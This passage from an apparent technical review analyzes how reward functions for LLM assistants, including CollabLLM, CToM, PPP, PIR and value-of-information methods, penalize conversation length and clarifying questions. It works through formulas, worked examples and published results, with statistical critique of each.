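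Imai and colleagues tested weights from 0.5 to 2. The resulting productivity rankings correlated with each other at 0.77 or higher for CoGym and 0.93 or higher for the visualizations. They also tried five other costs: total tokens, user tokens alone, agent tokens alone, all turns, and user turns. Across these, the correlations were at least 0.70 for CoGym and 0.91 for the visualizations. The lowest fractional weight was 0.5, but counting user tokens alone amounts to a weight of zero on agent tokens, so the tests cover both sides of 0.08.

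These correlations make the cost measures look more alike than they are, because every productivity score contains the same quality term. If quality and cost were unrelated, two unrelated cost measures would still produce scores that correlate at about 0.5. On the same assumption, a correlation of 0.70 between productivity scores corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4 between the costs. The broad findings may well hold if the weight changes, but a training reward also depends on how individual conversations rank, which can change a lot.

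Reading may deserve a larger penalty than its time alone suggests. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer has to understand and judge it, while the average reading rate comes from people who mostly had no such decision to make. Two to one is also close to the ratio for users who dictate, ignoring the time they spend preparing. The choice of 0.5 is defensible as a judgement, but the reading and typing speeds don't support it.

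### Why one price doesn't fit everyone

No single ratio of typing time to reading time would be right for all users. Someone who types 60 words per minute but reads English at 175 spends as long typing one word as reading three. For someone who types on a phone at 24 words per minute and skims replies at 450, typing one word takes as long as reading 19. A penalty that suits the phone user would be too small for long replies to the slow reader. Software can often detect whether a message was typed or dictated and on what device, so developers could adjust the ratio for that, but they have less evidence of how fast someone reads.

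Effort also depends on the kind of text. Pasting a 3,000-token error log takes two keystrokes, but a count of user tokens treats it the same as an essay the user wrote. A user might run a page of generated code without reading it, yet spend ten minutes reading one paragraph of a contract.

The effort of checking an answer is even harder to measure. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their cost measure doesn't capture it, and their quality measure can also miss it in the travel task. The rubric gives the top mark to a complete plan with named hotels and flight numbers, but the grader receives only the user's request and the finished plan, so a plausible flight number that the agent invented could pass. The user needs about a second to read the number and perhaps several minutes on the airline's website to find out that the flight doesn't exist. A link to the timetable would shorten that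 search, but its extra tokens would raise the reply's measured cost.

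## How do current training methods charge for conversation length?

CollabLLM and Collaborative Theory of Mind (CToM) both subtract a length penalty from the training reward, computed from counts in the transcript. CollabLLM counts tokens, while CToM counts turns as well as the user's tokens and the assistant's visible tokens. CollabLLM scores each reply by what is likely to follow it, whereas CToM scores the whole conversation after it ends.

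### CollabLLM scores a reply by its simulated future

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for language processing. The assistant could write complete code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, without checking whether the user wants that. Or it could ask which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. When Wu and colleagues compared two such replies, a reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for passing tests gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the clarifying reply contained no code.

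CollabLLM looks further ahead. From each candidate reply, the assistant and a user simulator continue the conversation several times, and the average reward of the resulting conversations becomes the reply's score. This is the multiturn-aware reward:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\,R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\,\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the assistant's reply at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation through that reply, $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. In the NLTK example, the question scored much higher than the code because the user's answers led to a correct program within the next few turns.

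Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations of each reply, each up to two turns long, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The short window saves computation, but the length penalty can cover only what happens within it. If a careless draft causes a correction four turns later, the draft isn't penalized for it.

The reward for a conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = R_{\text{ext}}(t,g) \;-\; \min\big[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\, 1\big] \;+\; R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

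$R_{\text{ext}}$ is the task reward, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. The middle part is the efficiency term. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as how engaging the assistant is.

### What a token costs in CollabLLM

At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the penalty for a 2,000-token conversation is 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. The penalty reaches its limit of 1 at 10,000 tokens, and further tokens do not increase it.

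That weight comes from a mathematics example in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for an open-source implementation of CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues used 0.0001 only for writing documents. For mathematics and code they used 0.0005, which penalizes each token five times as heavily but also lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens.

| Tokens in the conversation | Penalty at λ = 0.0001 | Penalty at λ = 0.0005 |
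|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wu and colleagues chose the lower weight for documents because long ones would otherwise reach the limit too easily. The same problem seems to arise in mathematics, where their untrained model generated an average of 3,400 tokens per conversation, well above the 2,000 at which the penalty reaches its limit. After that point, every possible next reply carries the same penalty of 1, so the efficiency term can favour short replies only early in the conversation. The verl documentation doesn't mention a limit. If its implementation has none, a 15,000-token conversation would lose 1.5 at the lower weight, and the penalty would keep growing with every additional token.

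It is also unclear whose tokens count. Wu and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on tokens that users read and write, which would include the user's own messages, but their evaluation reports only the tokens the assistant generated. The verl documentation calls the quantity `token_amount` without defining it. If only the assistant's tokens count, a ten-word question that takes the user 200 words to answer is penalized no more than any other ten words. If the user's tokens count too, typing a token is penalized the same as reading one, although typing takes roughly twelve times as long at the average speeds in the previous section.

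The engagement score can offset the length penalty, so an assistant can write a good deal more if the judge finds the extra text engaging. Wu and colleagues published a three-level rubric that gives the top level to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. If the levels correspond to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, moving up one level offsets the penalty for 5,000 tokens in the document task and 1,000 in the other two.

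### Simulated results for CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the replies with the highest multiturn-aware reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies and makes the higher-reward reply more likely. Offline DPO learns from conversations generated in advance. Online DPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, continue training on the model's own replies. The "proactive" baseline is the original model with instructions to ask questions and be concise.

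The task score in the table is, for documents, similarity to a target article; for code, the share that passes its tests; and for mathematics, the share of correct answers. Token counts are the assistant's average per conversation.

| | Documents: score | Documents: tokens | Code: score | Code: tokens | Mathematics: score | Mathematics: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 2,490 | 9.3 | 1,590 | 11.0 | 3,400 |
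| Proactive prompt | 35.0 | 2,180 | 11.0 | 1,510 | 12.5 | 2,900 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 2,210 | 11.7 | 1,350 | 13.5 | 2,880 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 2,000 | 14.0 | 1,350 | 13.0 | 2,590 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 2,150 | 12.3 | 1,350 | 15.5 | 2,400 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 13.0 | 1,310 | 16.5 | 2,370 |

Online DPO improved task scores by an average of 18.5% over the proactive prompt and used 13.3% fewer tokens. A language model also rated its interactivity 46.3% higher, though training had directly rewarded a similar score.

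The percentages look large partly because the starting scores are low. In mathematics, the four-point gain is eight of the 200 problems. If the model tried each problem once, each of the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. Token counts fell in all three tasks and under every training method except SFT on documents, which makes the reduction more convincing.

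It is harder to tell how much of that saving came from the efficiency term. Wu and colleagues tested six rewards on the document task. Three scored only the immediate reply, using helpfulness, the task reward alone, or the task reward with the efficiency and engagement terms. The other three were multiturn-aware rewards with windows of one, two and three turns. The multiturn-aware rewards led to better documents, fewer tokens and higher interactivity, and longer windows generally helped. But no version kept the simulated future turns and removed only the efficiency term. An assistant that learns to ask the right question early would probably have shorter conversations even without that term ($\lambda = 0$).

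### CToM revises before the user reads

CToM is designed to save the user from reading a draft that needs correcting. At each turn, the assistant chooses between asking a question, writing a draft, and submitting the last draft the user saw. If it writes a draft, it predicts how the user would reply. Fixed rules classify the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, for example by looking for question marks or words such as "still" and "instead". If the reply is classified as unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it.

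Zeng and colleagues train the assistant to predict the simulated user's reply to each draft, including the drafts it discarded. To get replies to the discarded drafts, they give each one to the simulator after the conversation ends. This training runs alongside GRPO, and they limit the prediction part of each update to half the size of the GRPO part so that learning to predict doesn't crowd out learning to do the task.

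The interaction cost is

$$C = 0.5\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.1\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\ell_u}{B_u}\right) + 0.4\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\ell_a}{B_a}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of user messages, including the opening request, and $\ell_u$ and $\ell_a$ are the total tokens in the user's messages and the assistant's visible messages. $N$, $B_u$ and $B_a$ are the limits for the task. Hidden drafts and predictions are free. The reward is then $R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01\,C$.

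Take an invented coding conversation in which the user sends four messages totalling 300 tokens, the assistant shows 480 tokens, and the final program passes three-quarters of its tests. The limits for coding are 6 turns, 2,000 user tokens and 600 assistant tokens, so

$$C = 0.5 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{300}{2000} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{480}{600} = 0.333 + 0.015 + 0.320 = 0.668$$

and the reward is 0.75 − 0.0067 = 0.743. Half of the cost comes from turns and almost none from what the user typed.

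The limits matter as much as the weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Dividing each weight by its limit gives the price of one turn or one token:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum turns, $N$ | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Limit on user tokens, $B_u$ | 332 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Limit on visible assistant tokens, $B_a$ | 1,024 | 600 | 900 |
| Assistant tokens that cost as much as one turn | 320 | 125 | 188 |
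| User tokens that cost as much as one assistant token | 1.3 | 13 | 9 |

In coding, then, one token the user reads is penalized as much as 13 tokens the user types. Reading and typing times would suggest nearly the opposite ratio. The penalty per turn partly offsets this, since a user who writes another message uses another turn. But the length of that message hardly matters. A 200-token reply adds 0.083 to $C$ for the turn and only 0.01 for the text.

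Zeng and colleagues describe the token limits as applying to each turn, but the formula divides the totals for the whole conversation by them. Longer conversations can therefore exceed the limits, after which further text adds no penalty. In mathematics, a model trained with the same reward but without CToM's drafting procedure averaged 2,255 visible tokens, over twice the limit of 1,024. The untrained model averaged 1,104.

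### How a weight of 0.01 can have a large effect

$C$ is at most 1, so the penalty lowers the reward by at most 0.01. In coding, passing one more test raises the reward more than any saving in effort could, unless the program has over a hundred tests. GRPO can amplify this small penalty, so it may still affect training.

In CToM, GRPO also divides the difference between each conversation's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four conversations all solve a mathematics problem, with costs of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their rewards differ by at most 0.006, but the standard deviation is also tiny, so dividing by it gives scores of +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. A penalty weight of 0.1 would produce the same four scores, because the weight cancels out.

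If the conversation with the largest penalty fails instead, the scores become +0.504, +0.500, +0.496 and −1.500. Training strongly discourages the failure and barely distinguishes among the successes. The penalty therefore matters most when the task rewards are equal.

Equal task rewards can also mean that all four conversations failed. Training then reinforces the shortest failure as strongly as it would the shortest success. On problems the assistant can't yet solve, this favours giving up early.

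### What happened when the penalty was removed

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user, and repeated the training without the effort penalty, without prediction training, and without either. They also trained the same model with "naive GRPO", which uses the full reward but no hidden drafts or predictions. The table gives task scores with standard errors and average visible assistant tokens per conversation. Writing scores measure word overlap with a reference article.

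| | Mathematics: score | Mathematics: tokens | Coding: score | Coding: tokens | Writing: score | Writing: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 1,104 | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 235 | 13.7 ± 0.4 | 259 |
| Naive GRPO | 74.1 ± 1.7 | 2,255 | 48.9 ± 3.2 | 253 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 353 |
| CToM | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 541 | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 460 | 19.1 ± 0.5 | 960 |
| CToM without penalty | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 871 | 54.4 ± 3.2 | 527 | 19.2 ± 0.4 | 1,396 |
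| CToM without prediction training | 77.8 ± 1.8 | 290 | 47.0 ± 3.1 | 571 | 18.0 ± 0.4 | 1,198 |
| CToM without either | 77.2 ± 1.8 | 581 | 48.1 ± 3.2 | 550 | 18.1 ± 0.4 | 1,168 |

Removing the penalty from CToM raised the score by 2.5 points in mathematics, 3.4 in coding and 0.1 in writing. Treating the two scores in each comparison as independent gives standard errors of about 2.3, 4.4 and 0.6 for these differences. All three gains could be noise, but the true gains could also be larger. In mathematics, the data are compatible with the penalty lowering the score by seven points or raising it by two.

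The versions were all given the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would give a more precise answer, but the published standard errors aren't based on that comparison. They also leave out the variation between training runs, and each version was trained only once.

The effect on length is clearer. Without the penalty, conversations had 61% more visible tokens in mathematics, 15% more in coding and 45% more in writing. The differences in mathematics and writing are about six and seven times their standard errors, while the difference in coding is just under twice its standard error. Every writing conversation without the penalty also reached the six-turn limit, compared with an average of 4.9 turns with it.

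The penalty shortened text less effectively when the assistant had no prediction training. Without that training, adding the penalty halved the visible tokens in mathematics, from 581 to 290, but left them about the same in coding and writing. In writing, the average conversation was already past the 900-token limit, so cutting some of the text would often not have reduced the penalty. In coding, the assistant instead reduced turns from 4.3 to 3.8 per conversation, as one would expect when a turn is penalized as much as 125 tokens.

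Prediction training raised the task score in all six comparisons, with and without the penalty. Only two of those gains are at least twice their standard error, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single gain. CToM's lead over naive GRPO is much larger than the noise in mathematics, borderline in writing, and much smaller than the noise in coding.

### Few turns can mean no collaboration

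The model trained with naive GRPO ended every writing conversation after one assistant message, which Zeng and colleagues describe as collapsed interaction. This used the fewest turns possible, but the model wrote the document without asking the user anything or finding out what was wrong with it.

The coding results show how much naive GRPO lost by not getting feedback. Among conversations where the first program failed at least one test, its average score stayed at 30.0 because it never revised the program. CToM's average reached 38.4 after one more turn and 46.2 by the end.

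The effort penalty probably didn't cause the collapse by itself, since the untrained model also ended every writing conversation after one message. The instructions may have contributed. Both models were instructed to ask questions first, but any complete document counted as the final submission, so neither could show a provisional draft. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples, so if all four conversations begin with a finished document, there is no useful question to reinforce.

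Collapsed conversations also make it hard to compare how much work users did. A user who never gets to reply types nothing after the opening request, so counting replies over all conversations would make the least collaborative assistant appear to require the least effort. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared user effort only among the four versions of CToM, and only in conversations with at least one user reply.

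On this measure, CToM needed 2.57 replies per coding conversation, versus 3.29 for the version with neither the penalty nor prediction training. For writing, the figures were 3.89 and 4.79. Users also typed 17% fewer tokens in each task. Part of the reduction came from prediction training, which cut replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing when added to the penalty.

In mathematics, the restriction changes the result. A mathematics conversation ends as soon as the assistant shows the correct answer, so leaving out conversations without a reply removes the cases where the first answer was right. Those cases asked the least of the user. Among the remaining conversations, CToM needed 2.24 replies and the version without either addition needed 2.42. Over all mathematics conversations, the reported turn counts imply about 0.78 and 0.73 replies, so CToM's apparent saving disappears. (In coding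 and writing, the turn counts imply that every conversation had a reply, so the restriction makes no difference there.)

### Encouraging the assistant to ask

After training, questions made up 32.7% of CToM's choices in writing tasks, 2.9% in coding and 0% in mathematics. To check whether the assistant had stopped exploring too soon, Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying its choice between asking, drafting and submitting.

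With the bonus, questions became more common in all three tasks, and scores fell. In mathematics, the share of questions rose to 22% and the score dropped from 79.6 to 72.6. The score fell by 2.1 points in coding and 0.3 in writing, both within the noise. The bonus also lowered all three scores for the version without the penalty or prediction training.

This is weak evidence against asking, because the bonus rewarded variety whether or not a question was useful. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so asking a question mostly wastes one of the four turns. The bonus also raised the share of decisions to submit in mathematics from 2.4% to 9.6%. Since a correct answer ends the conversation automatically, an assistant that chooses to submit is giving up with a wrong answer, which may explain some of the seven-point drop.

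## What should a clarifying question cost?

A user who asks for a flight to London may want the cheapest or the shortest. The assistant can guess and risk booking the wrong flight, or ask and take up some of the user's time. It should ask if the expected gain in success outweighs the burden of asking. To apply that rule, a developer has to quantify the burden as a penalty, and published training methods do this in very different ways.

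### When a question is worth asking

In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), Rao and Daumé ranked clarifying questions by their expected value, which is the usefulness of each possible answer weighted by how likely that answer is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same idea to decide whether to ask at all. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b)$$

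Here $b$ is the assistant's current belief about what the user wants, $V(b)$ is the expected success of the best action under that belief, and $b_y$ is the belief after the user answers $y$. If each question costs $c$, the assistant asks the question with the highest $\text{VoI}(q) - c$ if that value is above zero, and otherwise it acts.

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the user wants the cheapest flight. A correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, so booking immediately is worth 0.7. If the user always answers correctly, asking first is worth 1, so the question adds 0.3. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the assistant should ask.

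| Situation | Value of the question | Value minus cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure | 0.30 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 97% sure | 0.03 | −0.02 | Book |
| 97% sure, but a correct booking is worth 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 70% sure, and the user's answer is right 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.05 | Ask |
| 70% sure, and the user's answer is right 70% of the time | 0 | −0.05 | Book |

In the last row, relying on the answer is no better than relying on the original guess, so the question is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which presents a decision framework for assistants that take the initiative, makes the general point that an answer has no information value if it changes neither the assistant's beliefs nor the value of its options.

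Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these probabilities during the conversation, without any training. In one test, a game of twenty questions, the model had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a disease, worth 10. They compared the rule with simpler policies tuned to the cost, such as always asking five questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule scored higher than these policies at costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best alternative, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0.

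(These scores seem to be totals over eleven games. When the cost rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the policy of asking five questions per game lost 5.5 points, which implies 55 questions.)

If the probabilities are accurate, the rule can't do worse on average than never asking, because the assistant asks only when it expects to gain. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well for diseases, where the stakes were highest, than for animals.

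### When the user can correct a mistake

The flight example treats a wrong booking as final. If the user can correct it, the assistant also learns something by acting. Suppose that a correction costs 0.15 and always leads to the right flight. Booking immediately is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.955, and asking first is worth 0.95, so the assistant should book. More generally, if $p$ is the chance that the first guess is right and $r$ is the cost of a correction, asking is better when

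$$c < (1-p)\,r$$

The user incurs $c$ every time the assistant asks, but $r$ only when it guesses wrong, so guessing first may be better. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs made a similar observation about conversation: a speaker may do better to try a phrase and let the listener fix it. This reasoning doesn't apply when a wrong guess can't be undone, such as when the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket.

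*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes corrections in the calculation. Its method, REVOIR, also replaces the flat cost per question with a cost based on words. A message within its word limit has no cost. Above that, the cost rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. In the main experiment on ambiguous questions, the limits were 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, than any other method tested on the same small model.

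REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The penalty per question here was only 0.0005, so almost any expected improvement would have justified asking. The penalty therefore explains little of why REVOIR asked so few questions; it mostly stopped because it estimated that further answers wouldn't improve the plan.

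REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both need extra computation at every turn to simulate possible answers. Penalizing questions in the training reward can avoid this.

### PPP charges for the effort of answering

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents PPP, which penalizes each question according to how hard it is to answer. In its software task, the agent receives a vague version of a bug report, about 11 words long on average, and has to find the functions that need changing. The simulated user has the full report, which averages 194 words. In a separate research task, the agent searches documents for an answer.

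The simulator both answers the agent's questions and sorts them into three classes:

| Effort | What the user has to do | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information that is in the full request | +0.05 for the conversation if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | Think about it, then reply "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Do extra work, such as reading documentation or code | −0.5 per question |

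Sun and colleagues add these amounts to the task reward, along with a term for following the user's preferences about how to ask. A high-effort question is therefore worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.5. A medium-effort question is by definition one the user has no answer to, so it is never worth asking if the agent can recognize it in advance.

If an agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything, the evaluation also counts the whole conversation as high-effort, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake. The training reward, as published, has no such penalty. Its penalties apply to each question, so an agent that guesses without asking and fails loses only the task reward.

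Adding the charge might not have changed much. Sun and colleagues limit each conversation's total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with others, so a completely wrong answer would score 0 with or without a further deduction of 0.5. The same limit cancels the bonus for an agent that already has a perfect score, since 1.05 becomes 1. The bonus can matter in the software task, where the agent gets partial credit for finding some of the right functions. In the research task, an answer is either right or wrong, so the bonus can raise a correct answer's reward only if another penalty has already lowered it.

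### What the effort reward changed

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model and repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. The "proactivity" score is the percentage of conversations that the evaluation classifies as low-effort.

| | Software: task score | Software: proactivity | Research: task score | Research: proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
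| PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 26.6 | 47.7 |
| PPP without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 44.8 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 25.5 | 39.6 |

Without the effort reward, proactivity in the software task falls from 75.6 to 37.8, which is lower than before training. In the research task the difference is only 2.9 points on 100 test questions, so the effect there is uncertain. The effort reward doesn't seem to have harmed task performance. PPP's task scores are about the same as when the model is trained on the task reward alone, and slightly better than when only the effort reward is removed. Sun and colleagues say this slight advantage arises because agents trained without the effort reward tend to ask many poor questions instead of finding out what is blocking them.

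A preliminary experiment in the same paper gives a closer look at the questions themselves:

| Reward | Questions per conversation | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but also about 70% of the good ones, even though good questions aren't penalized. A likely reason is that the agent can't reliably predict which class a question will fall into. If it estimates a one-in-five chance that a question is high-effort, the average penalty for asking is 0.1, and not asking may be safer. The bonus recovers only a small part of the loss. It is the same for one good question as for three, so it doesn't reward asking a second.

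The effort classes also depend on which model assigns them. When Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with five different language models as the simulated user, its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but its proactivity score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5. Some of that variation may arise because the simulated users' answers differ in quality and lead the agent to ask different follow-up questions, but a measure of user effort that can move by nearly 15 points when the simulator changes isn't very precise.

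Some of the questions counted as "low effort" would also take real effort to answer. In one example from the paper, the agent asks what sequence of operations caused a confusing error, and the simulated user explains it in nearly 70 words of technical detail. At the composing speed of 19 words per minute reported by Karat and colleagues, a person would need about three and a half minutes to write that. The question counts as low-effort because the full bug report contains the answer.

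### PIR counts questions, but pays for the first one

*Reasoning While Asking* takes a count instead. In it, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model to pause its reasoning and ask when information is missing, a method they call Proactive Interactive Reasoning (PIR). The number of questions enters the reward through an efficiency factor:

$$E = \frac{N_{\max} - n}{N_{\max} - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of clarifying turns and $N_{\max}$ is the maximum, which was 5. A language model judges how helpful the questions were and gives a score $H$ from 0 to 1. A correct answer then earns

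$$R = S\,(1 + \mathbb{I}_{\text{ask}}\,E\,H)$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. $S$ is the base reward, and $\mathbb{I}_{\text{ask}}$ is 1 if the model asked anything and 0 if it didn't. With $S = 1$, the rewards for a correct answer are:

| Questions | Efficiency factor | Reward if H = 1 | Reward if H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25, but not used | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
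| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A correct answer after one perfectly helpful question earns twice as much as a correct answer without any. Even three questions earn more than none. Chen and colleagues intend the reward to favour answering directly when the request is clear. A direct answer earns the base reward, but the model can earn more by asking a question first, unless the judge scores the question's helpfulness as zero.

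The formula rewards the model for asking a first question and penalizes only the questions after that. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of success if it answers immediately, for an average reward of 0.9. If it asks one question with a helpfulness score of 0.5, its average reward is 1.5 times its chance of success, so asking is the better choice even if it lowers that chance to 61%.

The trained model's behaviour fits these incentives. On a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 49% of the ambiguous ones and 29% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. There was no comparison with the same model before training, so the reward may not be the only cause. The training conversations also started from deliberately ambiguous requests, so the model had little chance to learn when not to ask.

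Chen and colleagues also trained a version that had no user to consult, which gives a rough idea of what the questions were worth:

| | Without a user | With a user | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 20.8 | 32.7 | 1.80 |
| Code (% passing tests) | 10.9 | 22.9 | 1.29 |
| Documents (similarity to the target) | 41.1 | 41.4 | 1.00 |

Clarifying questions were associated with gains of about 12 points in mathematics and code, where the opening request left out information needed for the solution. In document editing the gain was only 0.3 points, which is probably noise, but the model still asked exactly one question per conversation, the number that earns the highest reward under the formula. A question could earn the bonus even if it hardly improved the document.

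### What happened when PIR rewarded only efficiency

In mathematics, Chen and colleagues changed the part of the reward that depends on the questions and retrained the model. When the reward included both efficiency and helpfulness, accuracy was 32.7% and the model asked 1.80 questions on average. When it included neither, accuracy was 27.5% and the model asked 2.04. Rewarding helpfulness alone produced the most turns, at 2.63. Rewarding efficiency alone produced the fewest, but accuracy fell to 25.1%.

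With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of the difference between 32.7% and 25.1% is about two points. The drop is much larger than the choice of problems would likely produce, though each version seems to have been trained only once. The difference between 27.5% and 25.1% is small enough to be chance, so it isn't clear that rewarding efficiency alone was worse than rewarding neither.

Chen and colleagues say that the model committed to an answer too early. Its reward may also have encouraged pointless questions. Without the helpfulness score in the formula, the model would earn the full bonus for asking any single question and then answering correctly.

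### Charging for questions that make no progress

PIR and PPP give one reward to a whole conversation, while *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) scores each question separately by what it uncovers.

They started with 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant and listed the goals and details in each one. They then made two versions of each request by hiding some of this information. In one version only the goal is unclear, and in the other most of the details are missing too. For example, a user writes only "Palo Alto Japanese food" when they want a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, with a private room, at about $120 per person. The simulated user reveals a hidden fact only if the assistant asks about it.

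For each request, a separate language model proposes several questions at every stage of the conversation, and the simulated user answers them. This produces a map of possible conversations before training starts. The reward for a complete path through the map is

$$R_{\text{path}} = F_1 - \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the number of questions and $F_1$ is coverage, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the answer uses the user's actual requirements and falls when it omits them or invents others. A question that uncovers $g$ new facts then earns

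$$R_{\text{turn}} = Q + \alpha \min(g, \delta)$$

$Q$ is the average reward of the paths that continue from a question. The question also earns an immediate bonus for each new fact it uncovers, up to $\delta$ facts. A question that uncovers nothing earns the average $Q$ at that stage minus $\lambda$.

As an invented example, let $\lambda = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 2$. "Which area, and what's the occasion?" uncovers two facts and has a $Q$ of 0.70, so its reward is 0.90. "What's your budget?" uncovers one fact and has a $Q$ of 0.65, so its reward is 0.75. "Do you eat raw fish?" uncovers nothing the user listed, so its reward is the average of the other two $Q$ values, 0.675, minus 0.05, which is 0.625.

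Training compares questions that the assistant could ask at the same stage. An equal penalty on all of them would cancel out, so $\lambda$ affects the comparison only by penalizing useless questions and paths that will need many more questions.

### Results of asking wisely

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None asked a clarifying question for more than 11% of the vague requests. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked a question and how well its final answers covered the user's requirements, before and after various changes.

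| | Goal unclear: asks | Goal unclear: coverage | Most details missing: asks | Most details missing: coverage | Complete: asks | Complete: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.49 | 2.0% | 0.38 | 1.6% | 0.58 |
| Instructions that encourage asking | 38.4% | 0.52 | 47.2% | 0.50 | 42.8% | 0.59 |
| Imitating the highest-reward paths | 82.0% | 0.60 | 85.6% | 0.63 | 6.4% | 0.71 |
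| Training on turn rewards | 88.4% | 0.64 | 91.2% | 0.67 | 5.2% | 0.74 |

The instructions made the model ask questions almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones. It learned to tell them apart mostly by imitating good paths, and training on the turn rewards added a few more points. When most details were missing, the trained model also recovered 0.87 hidden facts per question, up from 0.38 with instructions alone.

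It is less clear how much the questions improved the answers. Coverage rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where the trained model hardly asked anything, and by 0.15 on requests with an unclear goal, so the second gain may have little to do with asking. The gain was clearly larger, at 0.29, only when most of the details were missing. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM asked questions on just 3% of requests with an unclear goal and reached a coverage of 0.59, while the new method asked questions on 77% of them and reached 0.61.

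The experiments also don't isolate the effect of $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the lookahead value $Q$ lowered coverage by 0.06 to 0.07, and that removing the immediate bonus mostly lowered the number of facts recovered per question. They didn't report a version without the penalty for length or for useless questions.

They suggest that the model avoids unnecessary questions because training discourages asking when every available question brings little information. Their formula doesn't obviously do this. If all the questions at a stage have the same reward, training gives each a weight of 1, which still makes the model more likely to ask them. The model may have learned from some other part of the training data when to answer instead of asking.

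### Count the questions or the effort?

The decision rule needs a measure of the user's effort, and the number of questions is a poor one. Suppose two questions would each raise the expected task score by 0.1. One asks whether the user prefers morning or evening flights, and the other asks which version of a program is running on the office server, which the user would have to log in to check. With a flat penalty of 0.05 per question, the assistant should ask both. But if the user would give up 0.3 of the task score to avoid checking the server, the assistant should ask only about the flights.

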